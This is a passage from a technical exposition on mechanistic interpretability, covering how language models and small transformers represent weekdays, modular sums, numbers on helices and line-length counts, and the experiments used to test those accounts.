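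The circle is also awkward for facts that hold on scattered days. One threshold can pick out the weekend because Saturday and Sunday are adjacent, but it can't pick out only Monday and Thursday, because any straight line that separates those two from the other days would also have to include all the days between them in one direction around the circle. In the item code, the neuron needs only a weight on each of the two days.

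For counting, the advantage is reversed. A fixed shift such as "tomorrow" is cheap in either code, with seven weights in one and four in the other. But when the number of days varies, the item code needs a separate entry for every combination of a day and a shift. One neuron would respond to "Tuesday" together with "four" and pass its output to "Saturday", and with seven days and seven shifts there are 49 such pairings. On the circle, we write the shift as an angle too. If the day has angle *a* and the shift has angle *b*, then

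$$\cos(a+b) = \cos a\cos b - \sin a\sin b,$$
$$\sin(a+b) = \sin a\cos b + \cos a\sin b.$$

That takes four multiplications for any day and any shift. For example, Tuesday is (−0.22, 0.97) and a shift of four days is (−0.90, −0.43). The formulas give (0.62, −0.78), which is Saturday.

| | Item code | Circle code |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions for *n* items | *n* | 2 |
| Looking up one item | 1 weight | 2 weights and a threshold |
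| Gap between an item and its nearest rival | 1 | 1 − cos(2π/*n*) |
| Adding a variable shift | *n*² pairings | 4 products |

The bottom row makes the circle look slightly better than it is. A ReLU neuron cannot multiply two inputs, so a network has to approximate the products with several neurons or use a gated layer, as Llama does. Each neuron in a gated layer multiplies two weighted sums after passing one of them through a nonlinearity. The network also has to do a lookup to name the resulting day, and the gap in that lookup is small.

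A network that needs both jobs done can also use a code between these two extremes. If a layer keeps the first two planes at equal strength and we rescale the day vectors to length one, the dot product of neighbouring days falls from 0.62 to 0.20 and the gap grows from 0.38 to 0.80. This code uses four dimensions and eight products. The best compromise depends on how many facts and how much counting the training text requires.

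### When a rotation exists, and what a circle in a plot proves

Not every code for the day can support a rotation. Sun (2026), in *Transformation Laws in Neural Representations*, gives the general condition that if the network maps two inputs to the same activation vector, it must also map the transformed inputs to the same vector. Suppose a layer stored only the cosine of the day's angle. Monday and Saturday would both be 0.62, but the days after them, Tuesday and Sunday, would be −0.22 and 1, so no function of the stored number could give the next day's cosine.

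A linear map can correctly transform the coordinates a network kept only if the transformation does not bring discarded information back into them. For rotations at different frequencies, the network must keep or drop the sine and cosine of each frequency together. Sun tests a code for hue made of cos *h*, sin *h* and cos 2*h*. These three numbers determine the hue, but no fixed linear map can rotate them correctly, because computing the new value of cos 2*h* requires the missing sin 2*h*. Adding that coordinate makes the rotation exact. So a probe can read a variable perfectly from activations that no linear map can transform correctly.

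Sun's measurements concern hue in vision networks, not weekdays. When the hue of a rendered object goes all the way around the colour circle, the first two frequencies account for 84 to 88 per cent of the variation in the features. The rotation planes are nearly the same for objects of different shapes, with a cosine of at least 0.96 (1 would be identical), but the size of the circles depends on the shape. This is fairly direct evidence that different items can share rotation planes. It is poor evidence that training created the planes for a purpose, since an untrained network scored 0.976 on a measure of how purely the features preserve the rotation, and a trained one scored 0.868. Sharing planes was also not enough for a single linear map to work everywhere. A map fitted on half of the hues made large errors on the other half, which Sun attributes to how the features depend on the object's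 shape.

Sun also warns against reading too much into coordinates. The circle may be an ellipse in the network's own coordinates, planes of different frequencies may not be at right angles, and several copies of one frequency may mix. The angle between two days in a plot may therefore differ from the angle by which a circuit rotates them. Geometric scores can also mislead. On one such score, a random rotation can match the true change in hue better than a properly fitted map does, yet destroy the network's later behaviour.

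A circle in a PCA plot is weak evidence even without such distortions. For example, suppose the seven days are represented by vectors of length one, with a dot product of 0.1 between neighbours and right angles between all other pairs. This is almost exactly the item code, but the similarity between two days depends only on how far apart they are in the week, so the principal components span the Fourier planes. The first plane has 39 per cent of the variance, and the other two have 33 and 28 per cent. A plot of the top two components would show the seven days in order on a perfect circle, although the code is almost as good for lookups as the pure item code. To tell the codes apart, one has to check how much of the variance lies outside the plot, and then which parts of the representation the circuits use.

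### Finding circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B

The weekday circles were found using sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE's penalty discourages using two coordinates at once, so Engels and colleagues expected the dictionary to cover a circle's plane with many overlapping directions. To find such planes, they grouped dictionary features with high cosine similarity, then rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and looked at the results.

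They also needed a test for whether a two-dimensional cloud of points is a single feature or two simpler ones. They call a feature reducible if, after some rotation and shift, its parts are statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be. A feature is also reducible if, after such a change, it is a mixture of cases that never occur together and at least one of them needs fewer dimensions, as with a separate direction for each breed of dog. Real data rarely fits either definition exactly, so they measured how closely it fits each one. The first measure is the lowest mutual information between the two coordinates over all rotations, and the second is the largest share of points that fit in a narrow band around a line. An irreducible feature should be high on the first measure and low on the second.

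"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" sorted about 25,000 dictionary features from layer 7 of GPT-2 into 1,000 groups. The groups for days, years of the twentieth century and months ranked 9th, 15th and 28th on the combined score. A manual check of about 2,000 of the 2,700 groups in layer 8 of Mistral 7B found the days and months again but no other clear case. The paper leaves open whether multidimensional features are rare or the method misses them. The circles usually appear in the second and third principal components, because the first measures how strongly the features are active, so the full shape is closer to a cone.

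The test does not settle the choice between the codes. It is statistical, as Engels and colleagues acknowledge, and does not measure how later layers use the points. Applied strictly, it would count seven exact points on a circle as reducible, since a line through any two of them contains two sevenths of the data. Part of the weekday circle's score therefore comes from the spread of the points around the seven positions, and later work questions whether that spread is meaningful.

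Dictionary size also affects which features appear. A GPT-2 dictionary with 768 features has a single weekday feature, which responds to all seven days and lies near the average of the directions for individual days. It plays roughly the same role as the constant direction in the Fourier basis. The largest dictionary in the same series, with 98,304 features, has ten weekday features. Seven of them respond to one day each, and three respond to every day. Neither dictionary has features that act as the two coordinates of the circle. The order of the days appears only in the relative positions of the single-day directions.

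Years are less tidy, because even in large dictionaries most year features cover a range of years or a pattern such as the beginnings and ends of decades. But the angle in a plane fitted to these features also puts features unrelated to dates in rough historical order, with Saddam Hussein before Barack Obama and Obama before Donald Trump. This timeline is not the direction of any dictionary feature or of any principal component of the whole dictionary. The order has mistakes, such as placing medieval things at about the same time as fascism, and without an intervention we cannot tell whether GPT-2 uses it.

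### Moving the day around the circle

To find out whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave the models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Seven days and seven durations make 49 weekday prompts, and twelve months and twelve durations make 144 month prompts.

| Model | Weekdays correct (of 49) | Months correct (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
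| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-2 has the circles but does no better than chance, so a model can have the geometry without an algorithm that uses it. In 13 of Mistral's 18 wrong weekday answers, the answer was one day too early. A circle with small gaps between neighbours would produce these near misses, but so would a miscount along a line of numbers.

To replace the starting day, the researchers fitted a linear map from the top five principal components to a circle, moved the model's point to the position of a different day, and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all prompts. In the early layers of both Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this redirected the answer almost as well as replacing the layer's whole activation vector at that word. It usually worked better than copying all five components from another prompt. The effect faded around layers 15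 to 17, where the models copy the starting day to the end of the prompt.

At layer 8 of Mistral, the plane found by the SAE worked almost as well as the fitted circle. Each intervention's score is the original answer's logit (the model's raw score for a word) minus the new answer's, so a more negative number means a stronger effect. The average was −2.01 for the SAE's plane and −2.58 for the fitted circle. When the layer 8 maps were applied at layer 6 without refitting, the fitted circle had no effect (0.03), while the SAE's plane still scored −2.32. It seems that the SAE's plane stays the same across nearby layers, whereas the fitted one relied on details of a single layer.

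They then moved the point off the circle, sweeping over a grid of angles and distances from the centre. Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle. This is expected if the angle represents the day, but seven separate day detectors would produce the same pattern. Suppose each detector takes the dot product of the point with its own day's direction, and the answer is the day whose detector has the largest output. For a point at distance *r* and angle φ, the detector for day *k* outputs *r* cos(φ − 2π*k*/7). Changing *r* scales all seven outputs equally, so the answer depends only on the angle.

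The experiments therefore leave open whether any circuit turns the circle.

### Seven states or a continuous ring

Later work has asked whether positions between the days on the circle have meaning. Engels and colleagues had found that in Mistral, "very early on Monday" moves the representation towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" moves it towards Tuesday, as if the circle represented time continuously through the week.

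In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues fitted a smooth closed curve through the average activations for seven answers, the days of the week, in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B. When they moved an activation gradually along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the model's answer passed through Tuesday and Wednesday in order. When they moved it in a straight line, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours. Distance along the curve also correlated more strongly with the change in the output distribution than straight-line distance did (0.99 against 0.89). For months, the correlations were 0.89 and 0.53.

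This is a good argument for steering along the curve, but it does not favour the circle code over the item code. The curve passes through the average activations for Tuesday and Wednesday before it reaches Thursday's, so separate detectors for each day would also respond in that order.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, repeated the experiment in layer 2 of the same model, at the word for the day, and found that the model's behaviour changed in steps instead of smoothly, hardly changing near each day and changing quickly in between. They also measured how strongly a small push along the ring in layer 2 affects the activations near the end of the network. The effect was 3.7 times as large between the days as at them in Llama, 6.7 times in Mistral 7B and 1.3 times in GPT-2 XL. Gupta and colleagues think the earlier result was smooth because layer 28 is so close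 to the output that little computation remains to sharpen the difference.

They then looked for inputs that would fill the gaps. Stating the hour moved the representation in the direction that Engels and colleagues had reported, but by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases that don't mention time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far. Pushing the activation halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted for a train by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large push along a separate early–late direction changed it by one to two hours. So Llama represents the time of day mostly outside the weekday plane.

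Sentences that left the day uncertain did not fill the gaps between days either. For sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation stayed near the line from the centre of the circle to one of the two days, and moved towards the centre as the sentence became less certain. In ordinary web text, the days formed seven separate clusters after Gupta and colleagues removed a shift that context applied equally to all seven. That shift had caused most of the apparent overlap between days.

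Weekdays are discrete, so these results may not carry over to colour or other continuous variables. Low sensitivity is also an uncertain sign that a model treats a region as one state, as the researchers acknowledge. The evidence against a continuous weekly clock in Llama is still fairly strong, but it is not evidence against a shared rotation, because counting in whole days needs only the seven positions. The flat regions around each day look like the effect of thresholds, which the circle code needs for lookups, so they fit a network that recognises days individually.

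### Llama adds numbers instead

In the most direct test of whether a model turns the weekday circle, Llama 3.1 8B did not turn it. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) examined how the model answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" and similar questions about weekdays and hours. It found that the model treats August as 8, adds six to get 14, and only then converts 14 to February.

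They first searched for small subspaces whose contents they could swap between prompts to change one part of the problem. At the end of the prompt, just before the layer 18 MLP, swapping the starting month or the number of months succeeded over 95 per cent of the time. Just after that MLP, the success rate for the starting month was about 80 percentage points lower, which suggests that the MLP combines the two inputs. If it combines them by turning the calendar circle, the circle should be present at that point. A probe found a circle at the word for the starting day or month throughout the network, but at the end of the prompt it found no reliable circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25.

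Swapping between tasks provides stronger evidence. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant subspace from "six months after August" into a plain addition problem, the model tended to answer 14. Across such swaps, it gave the expected sum more than 60 per cent of the time, counting answers too high by exactly 100, and never named a month. A circle of twelve months could not produce this result, because 9 and 21 are both September on the circle, but the model gave different numbers for them. Copying from "6+8=" into a question about months produced February. For months questions that the model got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", the swap recovered the correct sum in 63 per cent of cases, so the model had often computed the right sum even when its answer was wrong.

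The comparison of 49 pairings with four products omits this method, which needs a reasonable number of conversions, with seven from days to numbers and thirteen from the sums 2 to 14 back to days. The addition needs almost no extra machinery, because the same circuit also handles months, hours and ordinary sums. A network trained only to add days would have no such shared circuit, so the small networks that researchers train on modular addition may be a poor guide to how a language model does calendar arithmetic.

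The earlier interventions are consistent with this account, because moving the starting day around its circle in an early layer would change the number the model later derives from it, and so change the answer. Mistral 7B may also work differently, since Feucht and colleagues studied only one model. Llama does appear to use shared rotations, but they act on numbers, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10 rather than 7 or 12. While answering a single weekday question, the model switches from a code for days to a code for numbers and back.

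## Changes of basis between the steps of addition

Llama's switch from days to numbers and back is too intricate for anyone to trace weight by weight, but a much smaller network makes similar switches that can be traced. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out each step by which a one-layer transformer adds modulo 113. The answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 + 20 = 7.

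### Adding on five circles

The network has 512 neurons and an activation vector of 128 numbers. It receives two numbers *a* and *b* and gives a logit to each of the 113 possible answers. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It first memorised those pairs and got the other pairs right only after about 10,000 passes through the training pairs. Researchers call this delay grokking.

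Each number enters as an individual item, a list of 113 entries with a single 1. The embedding, the matrix that turns a token into an activation vector, replaces this list with

$$\cos(w_k a),\ \sin(w_k a), \qquad w_k = \frac{2\pi k}{113}.$$

Later parts of the network use only five of the 56 possible frequencies *k*: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Each number therefore corresponds to one point on each of five circles and takes up ten dimensions instead of 113.

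Attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens, brings the two numbers together. At each frequency, attention and the neurons then form the same four products that add a shift to a weekday on its circle. The results are cos(*w*ₖ(*a* + *b*)) and sin(*w*ₖ(*a* + *b*)). To score a possible answer *c*, the output weights compute

$$\cos(w_k(a+b-c)) = \cos(w_k c)\,\cos(w_k(a+b)) + \sin(w_k c)\,\sin(w_k(a+b)).$$

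For a given *c*, the terms cos(*w*ₖ*c*) and sin(*w*ₖ*c*) are constants, so they can be ordinary weights. The logit for *c* is approximately a weighted sum of these cosines over the five frequencies.

Every cosine equals 1 at the right answer. A single frequency would barely separate this answer from the highest-scoring wrong ones. For an answer that is wrong by 8, the cosine at frequency 14 is 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112 is almost a whole turn. But the other four cosines are −0.99, 0.82, 0.99 and −0.42, so the total is 1.4 instead of 5. With equal weights, no wrong answer scores above 2.6. If the network used all 56 frequencies, the right answer would score 56 and every wrong answer −0.5, which amounts to the item code. Five frequencies separate the right answer clearly enough with far fewer dimensions.

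Each step is simple in a different basis:

| Step | Simple in terms of | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving a number | Items | One entry is 1 and the rest are 0 |
| Adding | Sines and cosines | 4 products per frequency, against 12,769 pairings |
| Applying the ReLU | Neurons | It acts on each neuron separately |
| Scoring the answers | Items | Each answer has its own logit |

The evidence for this account is unusually good. For 433 of the 512 neurons, sines and cosines of a single frequency, and their pairwise products, explain over 85 per cent of the variance. The weights from the neurons to the logits lie almost entirely along ten directions, two for each frequency. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the part of the neurons' activity along these directions, the loss halved, and when they removed that part, it rose to 5.27, worse than random guessing (4.73).

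Most of these changes of basis take place between layers, so they count only against the claim that one basis serves the whole network. A researcher could still give each layer its own basis. The last step is more awkward, because neither sines and cosines nor answers make both sides of the connection simple. The 113 directions along which the output weights read the neurons all lie in the same ten-dimensional space, much like Bushnaq's animals in the space of their attributes. If the variables are sines and cosines, a neuron at frequency 14 affects two of them, but each answer depends on ten. If the variables are answers, each logit depends on one, but the neuron affects all 113. This is a milder case than Bushnaq's because no other circuit uses a single sine or cosine at this point.

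The best basis also changed during training. The Fourier circuit formed between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, while the network was still getting new pairs wrong. The memorised answers, which a few frequencies cannot describe simply, disappeared only afterwards, so a description of the network halfway through would have had to cover both the circuit and the memorised answers.

*Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports Fourier multiplication in a different network, which reads its inputs one after another, and finds by intervening on the weights that that network's accuracy depends on the frequencies.

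### Clock and pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call this method the clock algorithm because it adds two angles, as one does to tell the time. They trained similar networks on addition modulo 59 and found that some use the same circles in a different way, which the paper calls the pizza algorithm.

A pizza network averages the two points instead of multiplying their coordinates. For one frequency *w*, the midpoint is

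$$\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\left(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\right).$$

The midpoint of the two numbers' positions lies inside the circle, in the direction of half their sum or directly opposite. On a clock face, the midpoint of 2 and 4 lies towards 3, and the midpoint of 8 and 10 lies towards 9. Both pairs add up to 6 on a twelve-hour clock, so the method must give the same answer for opposite directions. This requires only absolute values, which two ReLU neurons can compute, whereas the clock algorithm has to multiply. The method is weakest for pairs on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although their sums differ.

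The two algorithms therefore predict different logits:

$$\text{clock: } \cos(w(a+b-c)) \qquad \text{pizza: } \left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

Zhong and colleagues compared a standard transformer with one whose attention was fixed, so that it could not use attention to multiply. When they cut the second network down to one circle at a time, the pizza formula explained over 99 per cent of the variance in its logits and the clock formula about 75 per cent. The second network got 33 per cent of sums right with one circle and 91 per cent with three, because pairs that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. The standard transformer got every sum right with three circles.

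Clock and pizza are different algorithms, not one algorithm written in two bases. They predict different outputs for the same pair of numbers, whereas rewriting a network in another basis never changes its outputs. The embeddings alone can't distinguish them, because both algorithms start from numbers on circles and end with one score per answer. When Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention, networks switched abruptly between the two algorithms, and some learned neither.

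*Assign and Add* (2026) later studied a small model that adds numbers given either directly or through variables. The input to each neuron's nonlinearity is almost exactly a cosine of the first number plus a cosine of the second. The neurons therefore combine the two numbers, as in the pizza algorithm, but this does not show which function they compute.

### Representations and cosets

The trigonometric formulas apply only to addition around a circle. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) generalises them by treating addition modulo 113 as one example of composition in a group, which is a collection of operations that can be carried out in sequence, such as ways of shuffling cards. A representation of a group assigns a matrix to each operation, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for carrying out both operations in sequence. A representation is irreducible if it does not split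 into smaller ones. For addition modulo 113, the rotation matrices at each frequency form an irreducible representation. For other groups, the matrices of their own irreducible representations replace the sines and cosines.

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) argues for a description in terms of cosets, which are equal-sized classes of operations. For example, we can sort the six ways of shuffling three cards by where the top card goes, which gives three cosets of two shuffles each. Cosets are enough to compose shuffles. If the first shuffle moves the top card to the middle and the second moves the middle card to the bottom, the two together move the top card to the bottom.

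The two accounts can describe the same activations in different bases. Suppose each of the three cosets has its own axis. Applying another shuffle permutes the axes, so this is a three-dimensional representation. This group has no irreducible representation with three dimensions, so the representation splits into a constant direction and a plane in which the cosets are 120° apart. The weekdays' item axes split in the same way, into a constant direction and three planes.

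The two accounts can still disagree about what the neurons do. A neuron that detects "the top card goes to the middle" receives the same input for both shuffles in that coset. A neuron that reads the entries of the plane's matrices along an arbitrary direction usually receives a different input for each of the six shuffles. The reading directions can therefore show which account is right, at least when the neurons clearly fit one of them. The network that adds modulo 113 can't be used for this test, because 113 is prime and the only cosets in its group are single numbers and the whole group.

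### Numbers on a helix

Ordinary addition doesn't wrap around, so a language model also has to represent the size of a number. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* attributes the approximate size of the answer mainly to low-frequency waves in the MLP layers, and properties such as parity mainly to high-frequency waves in the attention layers.

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) fitted a more specific form. They modelled the activation vector at a number *a* as a fixed matrix applied to nine quantities: *a* itself, and a sine and a cosine with each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. They call this shape a generalised helix, because a line combined with a circle traces a helix. In their tests on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J got 80.5 per cent right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2 per cent and Llama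 3.1 8B 98.0 per cent.

To check that the models use the helix, they ran a sum with the wrong first number, replaced the activation vector at that number with the fitted helix for the right one, and measured how far the right answer's logit rose. They compared this with inserting the whole activation vector, and with inserting its first nine principal components. For GPT-J, the largest rise at any layer was:

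| Task | Whole vector | Helix | Nine principal components |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* + *b* | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 |
| *a* − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 |
| *a* ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 |
| *a* × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 |

The helix is the better nine-dimensional summary for addition and subtraction, but the worse one for multiplication and division. So circuits for different operations probably read different parts of a number's activation vector, though the table doesn't show which parts the helix leaves out.

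In GPT-J, attention heads (the separate units of an attention layer), mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices of *a* and *b* to the end of the prompt. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for *a* + *b*, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into logits. At some layers, the nine-parameter helix for the sum fits the activations better than 27 principal components do, which is strong evidence that the model represents the sum as a helix. Kantamneni and Tegmark think the MLPs produce this helix using the clock's trigonometric identities, but they could not isolate that computation. The helix for the sum also had less effect in Llama, which they suggest may be due to its gated MLPs.

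### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied individual neurons in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* and reached a different conclusion about some of the same models. They tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3 on the four basic operations, and argued that the models use a large collection of simple rules rather than a general algorithm or memorised answers. For instance, one neuron in Llama 3 8B is active in subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond when the first number is even.

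In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons per layer were enough to produce correct answers, or 3,200 neurons over 16 layers for each operation. An automatic procedure assigned 91 per cent of these neurons to a rule. About 45 per cent of the neurons important for one operation were important for no other. When Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons belonging to one rule, accuracy on problems the rule applied to fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 per cent. Accuracy on other problems fell less.

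These experiments show that the neurons matter where their rules apply, but they are weaker evidence that no wider algorithm organises the neurons. The researchers acknowledge that they chose the types of rule by looking at the neurons, and a neuron that responds to even numbers also reads the circle with period 2. The knocked-out neurons could therefore be parts of a Fourier circuit, described differently. Kantamneni and Tegmark found something close to this in GPT-J. They fitted the inputs of its most important neurons, about 1 per cent of the total, with waves of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 plus linear terms. When they replaced the real inputs with the fitted ones and held all other neurons at their averages, the model kept about 75 per cent of the performance that the real inputs gave.

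The two studies partly describe the same neurons, one before the nonlinearity and the other after it. The helix describes a neuron's input, and the heuristic describes when the neuron is active and which answers it promotes. The studies still reach different conclusions about whether these neurons together implement one general method.

### 36 + 59 in two descriptions

On the helix, adding means adding the positions on the line and the angles on each circle:

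| Part of the helix | 36 | 59 | Sum | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 36 | 59 | 95 | Size |
| Period 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | Odd |
| Period 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | Multiple of 5 |
| Period 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | Ends in 5 |
| Period 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 within its hundred |

If the model scores each answer by adding the four cosines with equal weights, 95 scores 4, its neighbours 94 and 96 score 1.1, and 85 and 105 score 3.8. The last digit is therefore easy to distinguish, but the tens digit depends on the line and the circle with period 100. In GPT-J, circles with longer periods are larger, which helps distinguish the tens digit.

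In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced the same sum through Claude 3.5 Haiku using attribution graphs, which show how learned dictionary features affect one another and the answer on a single prompt. The features came from a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can write to several later layers. In this description, one path combines "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" in a lookup feature for that pair of digits, which leads to "the sum ends in 5". Another combines "near 36" and "near 60" into "the sum is near 92". Together they identify the answer as 95, the only number close to 92 that ends in 5.

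Suppressing the features for the final 6 changed the answer to 98 and barely affected the size path. The same lookup feature was also active when the model had to give the publication year in a citation of volume 36 of a journal. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so the answer was 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for 9 + 9, the answer became 1998. This is good evidence that the feature carries the last digit of the sum in more than one setting.

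The model needs an intermediate step like this because a neuron's input is normally a reading of the first number plus a reading of the second. If *f* is that input,

$$f(1,4) + f(2,3) = f(1,3) + f(2,4).$$

If a neuron's inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 are both above its threshold, its input for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4 must be too. The neuron is then also active for a sum of 4 or 6, so no neuron can detect "the sum is 5" in one step. This is true whether the model represents the numbers as digits or on circles.

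Neither description has a separate operation for carrying the 1. The circle with period 100 handles the carry on the helix, and the size path handles it in the attribution graph. Adding numbers that span several tokens probably requires more than this. *Close enough?* (2026) describes a model of ten-digit addition in which answers tend to be off by one because noise pushes a carry signal across a digit boundary.

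### Can both descriptions be right?

A lookup feature for a pair of final digits could take its input directly from the helices for the two numbers. The parts of the helix with periods 2, 5 and 10 depend only on the last digit. If these parts are equally strong and we rescale the vectors for the ten digits to length one, the dot product of two different digits is never above 0.17. One dot product and a threshold are therefore enough to detect "ends in 6". Suppose a neuron adds the dot product for 6 in the first number to the dot product for 9 in the second. Its input is 2 when both digits match and at most 1.17 when only one does, so a threshold between these values makes it a lookup feature for 6 and 9. It can then write the helix directions for 5, the last digit of 6 + 9.

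A network built this way would represent numbers as sines and cosines before and after the addition, and as pairs of digits in between. The lookup features would supply the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate. At the input, features like "ends in 6" and the circles would be two sets of directions for the same space. In the middle, the digit-pair step would be a different algorithm from the clock's multiplication, because it would use thresholds instead of products.

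There is some support for this in Llama 3.1 8B, where Feucht and colleagues isolated 28 neurons that write to Fourier features of particular periods. A small number of neurons can thus produce the circles, but each neuron might respond either to a narrow set of digit pairs or to a broad wave. The digit pairs in Haiku could also come partly from the transcoder, which is trained to use few active features and so might split a few broadly active neurons into many narrow lookups. But some features in Haiku, such as one for numbers that begin with 95, can't be described well as waves, so the helix is an incomplete description too.

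Finding a helix in another model would not settle this either. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that models can arrive at similar representations of numbers but be organised differently to use them. In models trained on addition from scratch, how the tokeniser splits numbers determines whether Fourier structure appears. When each number is a single token, several strategies work, and the representation a model learns depends on the optimiser.

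Interventions on the addition step itself would be more informative. In 36 + 59, one could replace 36 with points on the fitted helix between 36 and 37 and follow the representation of the sum, much as Gupta and colleagues did for positions between weekdays. If the model rotates the circles, the sum should move steadily from 95 to 96. If it uses narrow lookups, the sum should stay near 95 and then jump. Many broad, overlapping lookups would also produce steady movement, so a second test is necessary. One could switch off the neurons that contribute most to the last digit of 36 + 59 and then try other sums that end in 5. If those neurons are narrow lookups, 46 + 29 should fail because it has the same pair of last digits, 6 and 9, while 37 + 58 should still work. If they are parts of a rotation, the damage should spread across many pairs of digits in a wave-like pattern. GPT-J would be convenient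 for both tests because its helix and heuristics have already been mapped.

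## Line-breaking described by features and by geometry

The helix and the digit-pair features came from different models, so it is hard to check whether they describe the same computation. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) applies both kinds of description to one task in one model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model has to decide where to break a line in text of fixed width, such as an old email or a court ruling.

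Suppose that lines can have at most 50 characters and the current line is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which has 42. The next word, "aluminum", would add nine characters including the space, for a total of 51, so the model should start a new line. If the atomic number is 50 instead of 13, the next word is "tin", which fits because the total is only 46. The model receives only tokens, with no information about how long each one is. It has to infer the maximum line width from earlier lines, count the characters in the current line, work out how many remain, and compare that with the length of a word it has not yet written.

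Gurnee and colleagues removed all the line breaks from a collection of prose and rewrapped it at fixed widths, using every multiple of five from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line of a text, Haiku predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability at every width.

Their dictionary was a crosscoder with 10 million features. A crosscoder is like an SAE, but researchers train it on several layers at once, so a single feature can have a direction in each of them. An attribution graph for the aluminum example outlined the algorithm. Features for the current character count and for the line width activate features for the number of characters remaining, and these combine with a feature for the word "aluminum" to predict a new line. The team had first tried to find the mechanism with only probes and patching, but made little progress because they were probing for the wrong variables,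 such as a mixture of token position and line width.

### Adding up the lengths of tokens

In the first layer, some dictionary features respond to short tokens, some to medium ones and some to long ones, and these ranges overlap. The geometric description starts from the average embedding for each token length from 1 to 14. These averages lie roughly on a circle in their first two principal components and oscillate in the third.

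Attention heads then turn token lengths into a running count. In an archival version of the study, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) report that attention affects the count four times as much as the MLPs do, and describe an idealised head that could count alone. The head attends to the last line break by default and moves a fixed share of its attention to each token after the break. If every token adds a vector in the same direction, with a length proportional to the token's number of characters, the head's output grows in proportion to the count.

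The real heads are cruder. For about the first four tokens of a line, one of them attends only to the line break and pushes the count towards 5 to 20 characters and away from 30 to 80. After about eight tokens it no longer attends to the line break, and its default estimate becomes 40 characters, or eight tokens of five characters each. It lowers this estimate if the recent tokens are short and raises it if they are long. Other heads make this switch away from the line break at different points in the line.

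Geometrically, the output of each first-layer head lies almost along a straight line, and the outputs add up to a curve. Five first-layer heads can predict the count with an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.93, and eleven heads in the first two layers reach 0.97. The geometry explains why the model needs several heads, since one head that writes along a line can't produce a curve. But it is easier to understand what a particular head does by thinking of it as choosing between rough ranges.

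### Representing the count

After layer 1 (the second layer, since numbering starts at 0), a linear probe predicts the character count with an R² of 0.985. The probe would score similarly whether the model stored the count along one direction or along a helix, because a point moving along a helix also moves steadily along its axis.

The crosscoder has ten features for the character count. Each is active over a range of counts. The ranges overlap and get wider further along the line. For most counts, two features are active. On the word "called" in the example, one active feature covers roughly 35 to 55 characters and the other roughly 45 to 65.

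For the geometric description, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer 2 activation vectors for each count from 1 to 150. Six principal components capture 95 per cent of the variance in these 150 averages. The averages form a twisting curve that looks like a helix in the first three components. The ten features reconstruct this curve closely, with slight kinks near the features' directions.

The curve twists because the model has to separate many counts in few dimensions. Ideally each count would be similar to its neighbours and at right angles to all the others, which is easy in 150 dimensions. The best approximation in fewer dimensions keeps only the strongest waves, much as one can keep only some of the three planes for the days of the week. With three planes of equal strength, the similarity of two positions an angle θ apart is

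$$\tfrac{1}{3}(\cos\theta + \cos 2\theta + \cos 3\theta).$$

This is 1 at 0°, falls to zero at 45° and −0.44 at 75°, and returns to zero by 120°. Gurnee and colleagues found the same rebound, which they call ringing, in the average vectors, the probes and the feature directions. It also appeared in a simulation of 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere, in which each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled the rest.

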